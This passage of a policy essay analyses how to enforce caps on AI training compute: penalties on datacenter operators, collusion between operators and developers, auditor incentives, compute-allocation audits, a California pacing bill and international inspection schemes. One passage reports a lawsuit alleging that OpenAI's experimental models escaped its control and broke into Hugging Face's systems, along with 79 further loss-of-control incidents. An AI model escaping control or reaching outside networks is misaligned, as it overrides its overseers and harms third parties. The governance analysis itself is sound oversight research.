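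Gatekeepers must also lack enough reason of their own to stop the misconduct. Cloud operators clearly meet this condition, since a customer that trains above the cap still pays its bills and may be one of the largest. Lawmakers have been too optimistic about such incentives before, or at least assumed them with little evidence. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, write that American courts and legislatures shielded online platforms from liability partly because they speculated that market incentives would make platforms police bad actors.

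It is less clear that operators can reliably prevent misconduct even when the wrongdoer has other options. An operator can switch off a job only if it recognises the misconduct, and a customer it rejects may find a less careful operator or go to a compute haven. Heim and colleagues therefore consider adoption by many countries essential. Within those countries, confining large AI chips to licensed datacenters helps, because every operator of a covered cluster would need a licence and have the same duties.

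The remaining condition is that legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Counting compute meets this condition, since operators already do it for billing, but checking what a customer's code does would cost far more.

Kraakman also distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and from chaperones, who monitor and influence a client through a long relationship. A cloud operator would make a good bouncer because it could refuse any large job that lacks a valid approval number, much as airlines, in an example from Heim and colleagues, must deny boarding after certain violations. It would make a poor chaperone because it can't see enough of the customer's work. An operator that starts an unapproved job of 10²⁴ FLOP should therefore be liable, since checking for approval is easy. Failing to notice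 a dangerous training method in a customer's encrypted code is much more excusable.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

An operator that cares only about money will host a forbidden run unless:

penalty × chance of detection > gain from the run

Suppose the run is worth $200 million to the operator and the authority has a 10% chance of detecting it. To deter the operator, the penalty must exceed $200 million ÷ 0.1 = $2 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, it must exceed $400 million. At 87%, the daily rate at which the simulated facility meter detected the hardest disguise, the threshold falls to about $230 million.

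Actual penalties are much smaller than $2 billion. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million over exports to a restricted Chinese company. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) calls this one of the largest penalties the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has imposed. A penalty of that size would deter a violator who stood to gain $200 million only if the chance of detection were above 79%. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, BIS describes an 18-fold increase over the roughly $16 million in penalties it collected in 2024, which suggests a total of about $290 million.

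An operator worth $500 million also can't pay a $2 billion penalty. Its owners can lose no more than the company, so at a 10% chance of detection their expected loss is $50 million, a quarter of the $200 million gain. No fine can deter them unless the chance of detection is above 40%. A licence could require a parent company to guarantee penalties, which would also stop a large firm from putting a risky datacenter in a subsidiary with few assets. Insurance would cover the penalty, but the operator would then have less to lose, so the insurer would have to monitor the operator.

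Managers can't pay billions either, but they can go to prison. Sanders and Casar say the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who try to violate or circumvent its bans, and a "corporate death penalty" on companies. Their summary doesn't mention datacenter operators, so it is unclear whether a manager who knowingly hosted a banned run would face the same sentence. Threatening prison is reasonable for people who knowingly help, but imprisoning someone for an honest mistake would be unjust, and compliance staff who feared it would probably report every customer.

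Losing a licence can cost an operator more than any fine it could pay, but closing a large cloud provider would also hurt its other customers. The Applied Materials settlement includes a milder version of this threat. According to Mondaq, BIS suspended an order denying the company export privileges but can activate it if the company fails to pay or breaks the settlement's terms.

Very high penalties also discourage operators from reporting violations. Suppose an operator discovers halfway through a run that its customer has lied. If the penalty is $2 billion whether the operator reports the run or is caught, reporting costs it $2 billion, while staying silent has an expected cost of $200 million. The authority would have to promise a much lower penalty, or none, to operators that stop the run and report it promptly.

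### Refused customers and useless reports

The $2 billion calculation is about an operator willing to break the law for profit. Most operators would presumably want to avoid a forbidden run, and the same penalty would affect them differently.

Suppose strict liability carries a penalty of $2 billion, one new customer in 10,000 secretly plans a forbidden run, and the authority detects a tenth of such runs. Each new customer then costs the operator an expected $20,000 in penalties. The operator would therefore turn away a university whose job would bring in a profit of $5,000, but would still serve a company that brings in millions. Kraakman counted such burdens on innocent people as a drawback of gatekeeper liability, and Zittrain cites a later argument by Assaf Hamdani that strict liability would deter online gatekeepers too much.

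If reporting a customer protects the operator from penalties, a worried operator can report the customer and keep serving them. Banks have the same option when they suspect money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when governments fine banks for failing to report money laundering.

In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which is too short to convey how suspicious the transaction looked. The government investigates, using any report as a guide, and fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report. It does not fine the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

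When fines are very low, the bank doesn't examine transactions. When they are moderate, it examines transactions and reports the suspicious ones. When they are too high, it reports everything, because even a transaction that looks clean might be criminal. The reports then contain no information, and the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would without them.

Takáts derives the lowest and highest fines that produce useful reports. In terms of computing jobs, they are:

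lowest fine = (cost of checking a job + share of jobs flagged × cost of a report) ÷ (share of jobs that are hidden training and get flagged × chance of discovery)

highest fine = cost of a report ÷ (share of unflagged jobs that are hidden training × chance of discovery)

Suppose one job in 1,000 is hidden training, and the operator's classifier flags 97% of those jobs and 3% of the others. Checking a job costs $100, and reporting one costs $5,000, including the trouble it causes with the customer. The authority discovers 10% of the hidden runs that operators don't report.

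lowest fine: ($100 + 0.031 × $5,000) ÷ (0.00097 × 0.1) ≈ $2.6 million

highest fine: $5,000 ÷ (0.000031 × 0.1) ≈ $1.6 billion

The $2 billion penalty is above the upper limit, so an honest operator would report every job. A poor classifier would make the limit much lower. If the classifier flagged only 70% of hidden training and also flagged 30% of other jobs, any fine above about $117 million would make the operator report everything, because the operator could no longer trust a clean result.

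Takáts also concludes, surprisingly, that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. A government investigates more harmful crimes more thoroughly, so the bank is more likely to pay for a missed report. In the example with the better classifier, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% lowers the upper limit on the fine from $1.6 billion to about $320 million.

His evidence comes from the United States. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives banks' reports, raised its fines for missed reports from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports filed by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions fell after 1999, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports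 whether or not anything looked suspicious.

These figures fit the model but don't prove it, because they are only a few years of national totals and the attacks of September 2001 changed much else about financial investigations. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used more detailed data on Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This suggests that closer supervision can produce more reports without making them useless. But a model by dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, shows that reducing reporting errors can also weaken deterrence.

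Over-reporting may be easier to control in datacenters than in banks. Takáts assumes that a bank can't explain in a short report how suspicious a transaction looked, and that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank saw. A datacenter operator could include its compute count and classifier score in each report, so the authority could start with the most suspicious runs. The operator could also keep the usage data, so an inspector could later judge whether a decision not to report was reasonable. This would make a negligence standard more practical for operators than for the banks in his model.

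Operators could automatically report every job above a set number of FLOP, which requires no judgement, and write individual reports only about odd cases. American banks do something similar: they must report every cash transaction above $10,000 and, separately, anything they find suspicious.

Takáts suggests lower fines, a fee for each report, and a safe harbour that temporarily protects banks with good reporting records from fines. A fee would make operators think before reporting an ordinary customer, but it might also discourage them from reporting a dangerous run. The authority could reduce that risk by refunding the fee whenever a report justified an inspection.

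Takáts rejects maximum penalties because banks are "honest informants" rather than criminals. Datacenter operators can be either, so the law should distinguish between the two. An operator that knowingly helps with an illegal run should face penalties large enough to outweigh the profit, and the people responsible should go to prison. An operator that checks carelessly should pay a much smaller fine, and one that followed the procedure in good faith should pay nothing.

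### What American law imposes now

Current US rules are closest to a knowing-help standard, but they depend on who the customer is and what the model is for, regardless of the run's size. The main text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on 13 May 2025, covers training for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. A licence may be needed if a party knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

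The statement lists three activities: supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will do such training, changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, and any support or service by a "U.S. person" that may assist the training. An American operator could therefore be liable for renting out computing power even if it never shipped a chip. BIS can also restrict foreign companies' access to American technology by putting them on its Entity List, and it doesn't have to show that they broke the export rules.

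"Knowledge" here includes "an awareness of a high probability", as the law firm Hughes Hubbard points out, and BIS forbids companies to "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. An operator that told its staff not to open the usage data could therefore be liable, while one that forgot to assign anyone to review it would have a better defence.

Lawyers think the statement may move the standard closer to negligence. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes a customer's Chinese headquarters as a red flag that calls for further checks, and says ignoring it could be enough for BIS to act. Miller & Chevalier says the statement puts cloud providers on notice, which may let BIS attribute knowledge to them in some cases.

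The remote-access rule of November 2026 goes further by requiring datacenters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of advanced chips through the cloud, the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, said that existing "physical export controls" don't apply to remote access, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026).

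The prominent enforcement cases so far are about goods and software. The Applied Materials case was over shipments of manufacturing equipment. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, paid a $95 million administrative penalty in 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

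The case closest to cloud computing involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that, as Tang reports, provides computing power to Chinese companies from datacenters in Southeast Asia. On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors announced new charges against three people accused of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia technology to China. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the three acted partly for Megaspeed and its customers. The charges are unproven and concern the movement of servers, so even convictions would do little to clarify how closely an operator must watch what its customers train.

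## Developers that run their own datacenters

Penalties on datacenter operators work best when the operator is a separate firm from the developer and has something to lose by helping it break the rules. Many of the companies that train the largest models run their own datacenters or share interests with the operator.

### Who owns the chips that leading developers use

A self-hosting developer trains in datacenters it operates, so it would be checking its own runs. An independent operator rents chips to a developer and has no other interest in the developer's success. Other operators own part of the developer they serve, so they profit when its models do well.

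| Developer | Who runs its main datacenters | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | Customer, partly owned by Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and others | Customer, partly owned by Amazon and Google |
| Google | Google | Self-hosting |
| Meta | Mostly Meta | Self-hosting |
| xAI | xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Self-hosting |

Some cloud companies have large stakes in AI developers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft said it owned roughly 27% of the company, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By the end of 2024 Amazon had committed to investing $8 billion in Anthropic, and court filings from early 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. In China, Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. Later investment rounds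 have probably changed these percentages.

An operator may depend on a customer even if it owns no part of that customer. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. An operator with a contract that large would find it hard to report its customer. A customer can also own part of its operator. Under a contract announced in March 2025, OpenAI was to receive $350 million of shares in CoreWeave, one of its operators.

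Some developers that run their own datacenters also rent chips to other developers and invest in them. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models, rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of Anthropic. A regulator would have to apply the rules to each training run separately, because the same datacenter could host runs by its operator, by a company the operator partly owns and by an unrelated customer.

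### A regulator, an operator and a hidden bargain

The economist Jean Tirole analysed a similar problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an employer hires a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes sees evidence that conditions are good and the worker could produce more. The worker would rather blame bad conditions and work less, so he offers the supervisor a favour for hiding the evidence. Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it.

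He concludes that the employer should set pay so that the supervisor and the worker gain nothing from a secret deal. The supervisor must earn more by handing over unwelcome evidence than the worker would pay to suppress it. In a licensing scheme, the regulator is the employer, the operator is the supervisor and the developer is the worker.

Suppose a forbidden run is worth $1 billion to a developer. If the authority detects it, the developer pays a penalty of $2 billion and the operator pays $1 billion. With a 30% chance of detection, the developer's expected penalty is $600 million, so it can offer the operator up to $400 million for its help. The operator's expected penalty is $300 million, so any payment between $300 million and $400 million leaves both better off.

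With a 40% chance of detection, the developer can offer at most $200 million, but the operator needs at least $400 million, so they can't agree. In general, a hidden bargain pays if:

gain from the run > chance of detection × (developer's penalty + operator's penalty) + cost of arranging and hiding the deal

How well the penalties deter the deal depends only on their sum. Moving $500 million from the operator's penalty to the developer's would change the size of the bribe but would not prevent the deal, provided both firms could pay their penalties.

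The authority could instead reward the operator for reporting the developer's offer. If the reward were $200 million, the operator in the 30% case would need a bribe of at least $500 million, more than the developer can afford. The authority would pay only when somebody made such an offer. But this assumes that operators can't forge evidence, which is less safe to assume here than it was for Tirole's supervisor, because operators measure the computing themselves.

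An ownership stake can make a bribe unnecessary. Suppose the operator owns 27% of the developer and the chance of detection is again 30%. If the run is worth more than about $1.7 billion to the developer, the operator's share of the expected profit exceeds its expected penalty of $300 million. The operator then gains by ignoring the run even if the developer offers nothing and the two firms never discuss it, so investigators would find no secret payment.

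### When the operator and the developer are the same firm

A self-hosting developer doesn't have to find a willing operator, agree on a price or hide a payment, so the last term in the formula disappears. If the law fines the firm only as a developer, the operator's penalty also disappears. In the example with a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty then falls from $1.2 billion to $800 million, and the $1 billion run becomes profitable.

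Legislators could fix this by fining the firm for both roles. But detection is likely to be harder because fewer outsiders know about the run. If the chance of detection fell from 40% to 30%, even the full $3 billion in penalties would cost the firm only $900 million on average. Penalties would have to exceed $3.3 billion to deter the firm.

Suppose 60 people at the developer and 40 at the operator could recognise a forbidden run, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Without the operator's 40 people, it falls to about 45%. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues don't decide independently and a company can divide the work so that few of them understand all of it.

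Billing records are also much less useful when a developer runs its own datacenters. The developer may charge its research department for chips, but the same management controls both sides of the transaction. Chip suppliers' records are still useful, such as Broadcom's records of the TPU chips it ships to Google. They can show how much computing a company could have done, but not how it used the chips.

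Developers that run their own datacenters are usually rich, which helps the regulator. Google and Meta could pay fines that would bankrupt a small operator, and they have other businesses to protect. When they train their own models, they also can't blame a customer for lying to them.

Still, a regulator would have to rely heavily on such a company's own reports, and companies know of failures that outsiders have missed. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over its testing of experimental models. Bonta says the models got out of the company's control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. These incidents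 show how much a regulator might never learn without the company's cooperation, although they were not compute violations.

### Separate owners, inspectors and whistleblowers

The most direct remedy is to forbid developers from owning the datacenters they train in. This would bring back a second firm with its own staff and invoices, which would face its own penalty. It would also be very disruptive, since Google, for example, designs its chips, datacenters and models to work together. An operator that was split off but had only one customer would hardly be independent. A ban would therefore have to cover shareholdings too, and probably limit how much of an operator's income could come from one developer.

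A milder version could follow EU electricity law, which lets some energy companies keep their transmission lines if an independent operator runs them. A developer could keep its chips while an independent firm controlled the software that assigns jobs to them and refused any large job without an approval number. The firm would need far fewer people than a cloud company, but the developer's engineers would still have physical access to the machines.

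Regulators could instead station inspectors at AI developers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to leading AI companies and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. The article argues that governments could verify a slowdown this way without waiting years for better monitoring technology.

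In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) agrees that the technical tools aren't ready, but writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting datacenters down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools, he writes, would let the datacenters reopen. The two views differ over how much inspectors could verify while the chips kept running. By reading messages and logs, inspectors could expose a large project that needs many staff, but they would find much less evidence of a small hidden run.

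Inspectors who work beside the same engineers for years may come to trust them too much, or hope for a job at their company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits how long they may stay at one site. Pairing inspectors from rival states makes bribery harder, because a company would have to win over both, and counters a government's temptation to protect its own firms. But it also gives rivals access to trade secrets.

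Whistleblower rewards restore some of the incentive that Tirole's supervisor had. Rewarding the operator is pointless when the operator is also the developer, but employees can still gain by reporting their employer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At 10%, a $2 billion penalty would bring an employee $200 million. If rewards raised each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 2% in the earlier example, the 60 people at the self-hosting developer would expose the run about 70% of the time, more often than the 100 people at two firms would without rewards.

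Employees who own shares in the company would still lose money if it paid a large fine, and many would fear for their careers. Whistleblowers therefore need legal protection as well as money. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists whistleblower protection and independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in AI regulation.

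Measurements from outside the building, such as readings from a power meter that belongs to the grid company, are harder for a developer to falsify. But power readings reveal hidden training best at a site that has declared only inference, and self-hosting developers may train and serve models at the same site. A licence could require them to use separate halls with separate power supplies. If power use in the inference hall then showed the rhythm of a training run, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

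### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one that reports more than the company would like. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, a state in western India. Many industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

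The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reformed system assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Other teams repeated 20% of the auditors' readings as a check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

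Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants in the reformed system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (about a fifth of the typical spread among plants), and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

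This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. The plants were under the same laws and regulator, and random selection makes it unlikely that the reformed group was simply more honest. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the main comparison can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. A government that copied only the central fund might get much less improvement.

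The principle probably transfers well to AI, since a compute cap also gives companies a reason to want a reported figure just below the limit, but the effect may be smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, so losing one client mattered little to an auditor who was assigned clients at random. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so an auditor will soon meet the same companies again and may hope for other work from them. A regulator could appoint auditors for a single fixed term and forbid them to work for any developer for some years after.

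Repeating a measurement is also harder. A second team can return to a chimney the next day, but a training run may be over before anyone checks it. Auditors would need records that the developer could not alter, and enough chips to rerun parts of a job. Even if audits improved as much as they did for pollution, about a fifth of the false reports would remain. That would be a great success for pollution, where the average matters, but a cap meant to stop every dangerous model can fail if auditors miss one run.

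### Dean and Larsen's plan to audit all of a developer's compute

An auditor who checks only the runs a developer has declared will miss any undeclared ones. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore argues that auditors must confirm both that the computing they can see matches the company's account and that the company has no hidden computing. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which wants companies to delay developing more capable AI, a policy it calls pacing. He thinks even a rule that only requires approval before training needs this kind of audit.

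Lifland also sees a danger in delaying only training runs, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms in the meantime. Capabilities could then jump when the authority approved a run, and someone might steal the unused improvements. He would therefore limit all the computing a company uses for AI research, including experiments.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such an audit. The company first logs every job in a database, recording the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also records the owner, the code and data, and links to any jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, it records the user, the model and whether the output is later used in training. It also includes the text, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

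The company then converts the hours for different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs using both AI and human judgement. The important distinction is whether a job makes models more capable. Research that improves both safety and capability counts as capability work. Dean and Larsen admit that the distinction is hard to define precisely. Idle chips get their own category, so that the total covers all of the company's chips.

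Next, the company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities, weighted toward larger projects. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, and move to financial disclosures or a stricter law as soon as possible.

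In one example, a company uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable, including 2% to serve customers whose data it later uses in training. Under a slowdown, the 66% falls to 20%, and the share used to serve other customers rises from 19% to 51%.

Dean and Larsen conclude that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. The estimate depends on those measures working as intended and on auditors consistently distinguishing capability research from other work. It is based on reasoning, and no trial supports it. In their repost, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

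An audit with an error of 6% could verify a general slowdown but couldn't enforce the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on a training run. Suppose the error is 6% of all the compute of a company with a million H100-equivalents. If the company declared that 20% of its compute went to capability work, the true share could be 26%, still much less than 66%. But 6% of its chips is 60,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 8-bit precision and half their full speed, these could complete a run at the cap in less than five hours, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 195 days.

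A limit on the share of compute used for capability work also weakens as companies buy more chips. Reducing that share from 66% to 20% cuts capability compute by a factor of 3.3. The world's AI compute has grown about that much each year since 2022, so a company growing at the same rate would return to its original amount of capability compute after a year. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the year to prepare a more durable policy.

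The plan could still change behaviour inside a company. Dean and Larsen list deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to the leadership among the remaining risks. But they expect that a chief executive who could be punished for a false report would want the company's own staff to check it carefully. Those staff would again provide supervision inside the firm, though their careers would still depend on the people they supervise.

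### California's bill on monthly compute reports

A California bill would make part of this idea law. On 7 December 2026, with Bonta and two advocacy groups as sponsors, state senator Josh Becker put forward the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. His announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, says the bill aims for greater transparency, accountability and safeguards against "rapidly escalating AI capabilities".

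A California bill would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit compute, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay or restrict a company's own use of models that automate AI research. Before taking any of these steps, the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

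Focal News adds that the cap would limit the share of compute spent on AI systems that build more capable successors, and that the office would review the limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

The bill goes well beyond SB 53, which a California Assembly analysis describes as taking a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Legislators had planned to add independent audits to SB 53 from 2030 but dropped them before it passed. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

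The new bill would let the state regularly check developers that run their own datacenters, because the reports cover a company's own computing regardless of who owns the datacenter. As reported, the bill does not require approval of individual training runs, so a company could still train a very large model while staying within its monthly share.

Becker said the sponsors were still determining how much the evaluations would cost. If each company chose and paid its own evaluator, California would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could instead charge the companies a levy, choose the evaluators itself and pay others to repeat some of the evaluations.

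A proposal from other California lawmakers would go further and station independent safety auditors inside the firms building the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The question of who appoints and pays the auditors would arise again, and it would matter more because they would work every day alongside the people they were checking.

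### Why antitrust law is a separate problem

In Tirole's model, collusion means that a supervisor and the party it supervises secretly cooperate against the regulator, as when an operator hides its customer's training run. Antitrust law uses the word for agreements among competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit production at their customers' expense. Two developers that agree to train less could be accused of collusion in this antitrust sense, even if they do so openly and for safety.

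Chatbot subscribers made that accusation on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The case is not about hidden training runs or dishonest operators. Similar public statements are also weak evidence of an agreement, because people can reach the same opinion about a risk independently.

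The threat of such lawsuits could still discourage companies from adopting audits together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, by Senator Scott Wiener and two other state legislators, urges the leading companies to agree on a slower, independently verified pace until safety research catches up. This would require an actual agreement between competitors, which is easier to attack in court than similar speeches.

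If all developers published reports every two weeks on how many chip-hours they used for research, they could use the reports to check whether the others were keeping to a secret agreement to slow down. Auditors could reduce this risk by giving detailed figures only to the regulator and publishing broad totals later.

A legal duty carries less antitrust risk for the companies than a private agreement. American courts generally exempt conduct from federal antitrust law when a state has clearly adopted a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how companies carry it out. A California law under which officials set the limits and reviewed them every quarter would have a good chance of meeting that test. The companies could then follow the same limits without agreeing on them among themselves.

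## Hosting licensed facilities under an agreement between states

Auditors can check a company if its government wants the audit to succeed. But a government may want its own companies to outcompete foreign ones, so rival states will not trust its account of what happens inside its datacenters. An agreement between states therefore has to settle where licensed facilities are located and what foreigners may do inside them.

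### Four ways to host a facility

In the simplest arrangement, firms own datacenters in their own country and an international agency inspects them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants. Rival states can instead post inspectors at each other's sites. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspections of former missile factories for thirteen years. Inspectors could watch the gates and weigh or scan departing vehicles, but could not enter the sites.

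States can also own a facility jointly, or place one in a third state that is not closely allied with either rival. The table shows how each arrangement would most plausibly work, though a treaty could change many of the entries.

| | National site, international inspectors | National site, rival's inspectors | Jointly owned site | Site in a third state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Host's firms | Host's firms | Partner states, through a joint body | Foreign developers or their governments |
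| Who licenses the site | Host's regulator, to an agreed standard | Host's regulator | Joint body, with the host's consent | Host, on terms set by treaty |
| Who can stop a run | Host's regulator, perhaps on the agency's orders | Host's regulator, and the rival if it has a veto | Either partner | Host, and any state with a veto |
| Whose courts have jurisdiction | Host's | Host's, except over inspectors with immunity | Host's, with arbitration between partners | Host's, unless the treaty applies foreign law |
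| If the host seizes the site or expels inspectors | Host keeps its firms' chips and others can't see their use | The same, but the rival can expel inspectors in return | Host gains its partner's chips | Host gains foreign chips |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines the first two arrangements. Firms keep their chips, an international technical body coordinates monitoring, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run in the monitored band.

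### Inspectors' access and legal status

Under the draft, inspectors must have physical access to every declared facility. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that a team should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. This rule would help a larger team arrive before anyone could remove thousands of chips. It could not replace inspectors and equipment already on site, because in 12 hours a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete four runs at the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

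States must also keep the number of sites low enough to monitor, though the draft sets no figure. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector at a site around the clock would take about ten people, allowing for shifts and leave. If all the estimated 335 to 1,325 datacenters that draw more than 10 megawatts held AI chips, they would need roughly 3,000 to 13,000 inspectors. Cameras could reduce that number. The IAEA uses more than 1,400, along with 400 radiation and other sensors.

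The draft adds challenge inspections for suspected violations. Any member may request one, but the executive council, which starts with only the United States and China, must approve it unanimously. The host then has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, other states may watch it, and their officials may search people and vehicles that leave. Both the host and the requesting state must accept the inspectors. No state has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

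Inspectors who approve training runs may not take data or storage devices out of the building. But the draft does not define inspectors' legal status, so a host could arrest one as a spy just before an unfavorable report. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the same protection from arrest as diplomats and lets states reject individual inspectors in advance. Similar immunity would make sense here, although a host might then only be able to expel an inspector who stole a trade secret. The treaty could require the inspector's home state to prosecute the theft or waive the immunity.

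### Certifying governments and controlling chip exports

Belfield would rely more on national regulators. His proposed International AI Agency would set common standards, monitor whether states and companies followed them, and promote access to AI. It could eventually inspect datacenters itself. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state that lost its certification could regain access by correcting the problem.

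The threat to cut off a state's chip supply is credible because chips soon become outdated, so a stockpile won't keep the state at the frontier for long. The threat is weaker against a state that makes its own chips. Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because they fear Chinese espionage. The scheme is therefore better suited to states that import chips than to the rivalry between the United States and China.

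Certification can also miss individual violations, because a firm may secretly train above the cap even in a state with good laws and a competent regulator. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) use the term "indirect verification" for checks that rely on domestic regulators. They expect inspected states to prefer such checks because they help protect secrets, and other states to prefer direct inspection because it gives more reliable information.

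### A datacenter that both rivals verify

Harack and colleagues also propose a "neutral mutually verified data center", run by a third state or an international institution. Both rivals would inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

The neutral site's main job would be to check computing done elsewhere. While a developer trains a model in its own datacenter, the hardware there produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix the data without revealing it. The developer later sends the code and data to the neutral site in encrypted form. Software there checks them against the commitments, so the developer can't substitute a more innocuous job. The rival state's tests then run on the data, and both sides learn the results without seeing each other's data or tests. Finally, the site deletes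 the data.

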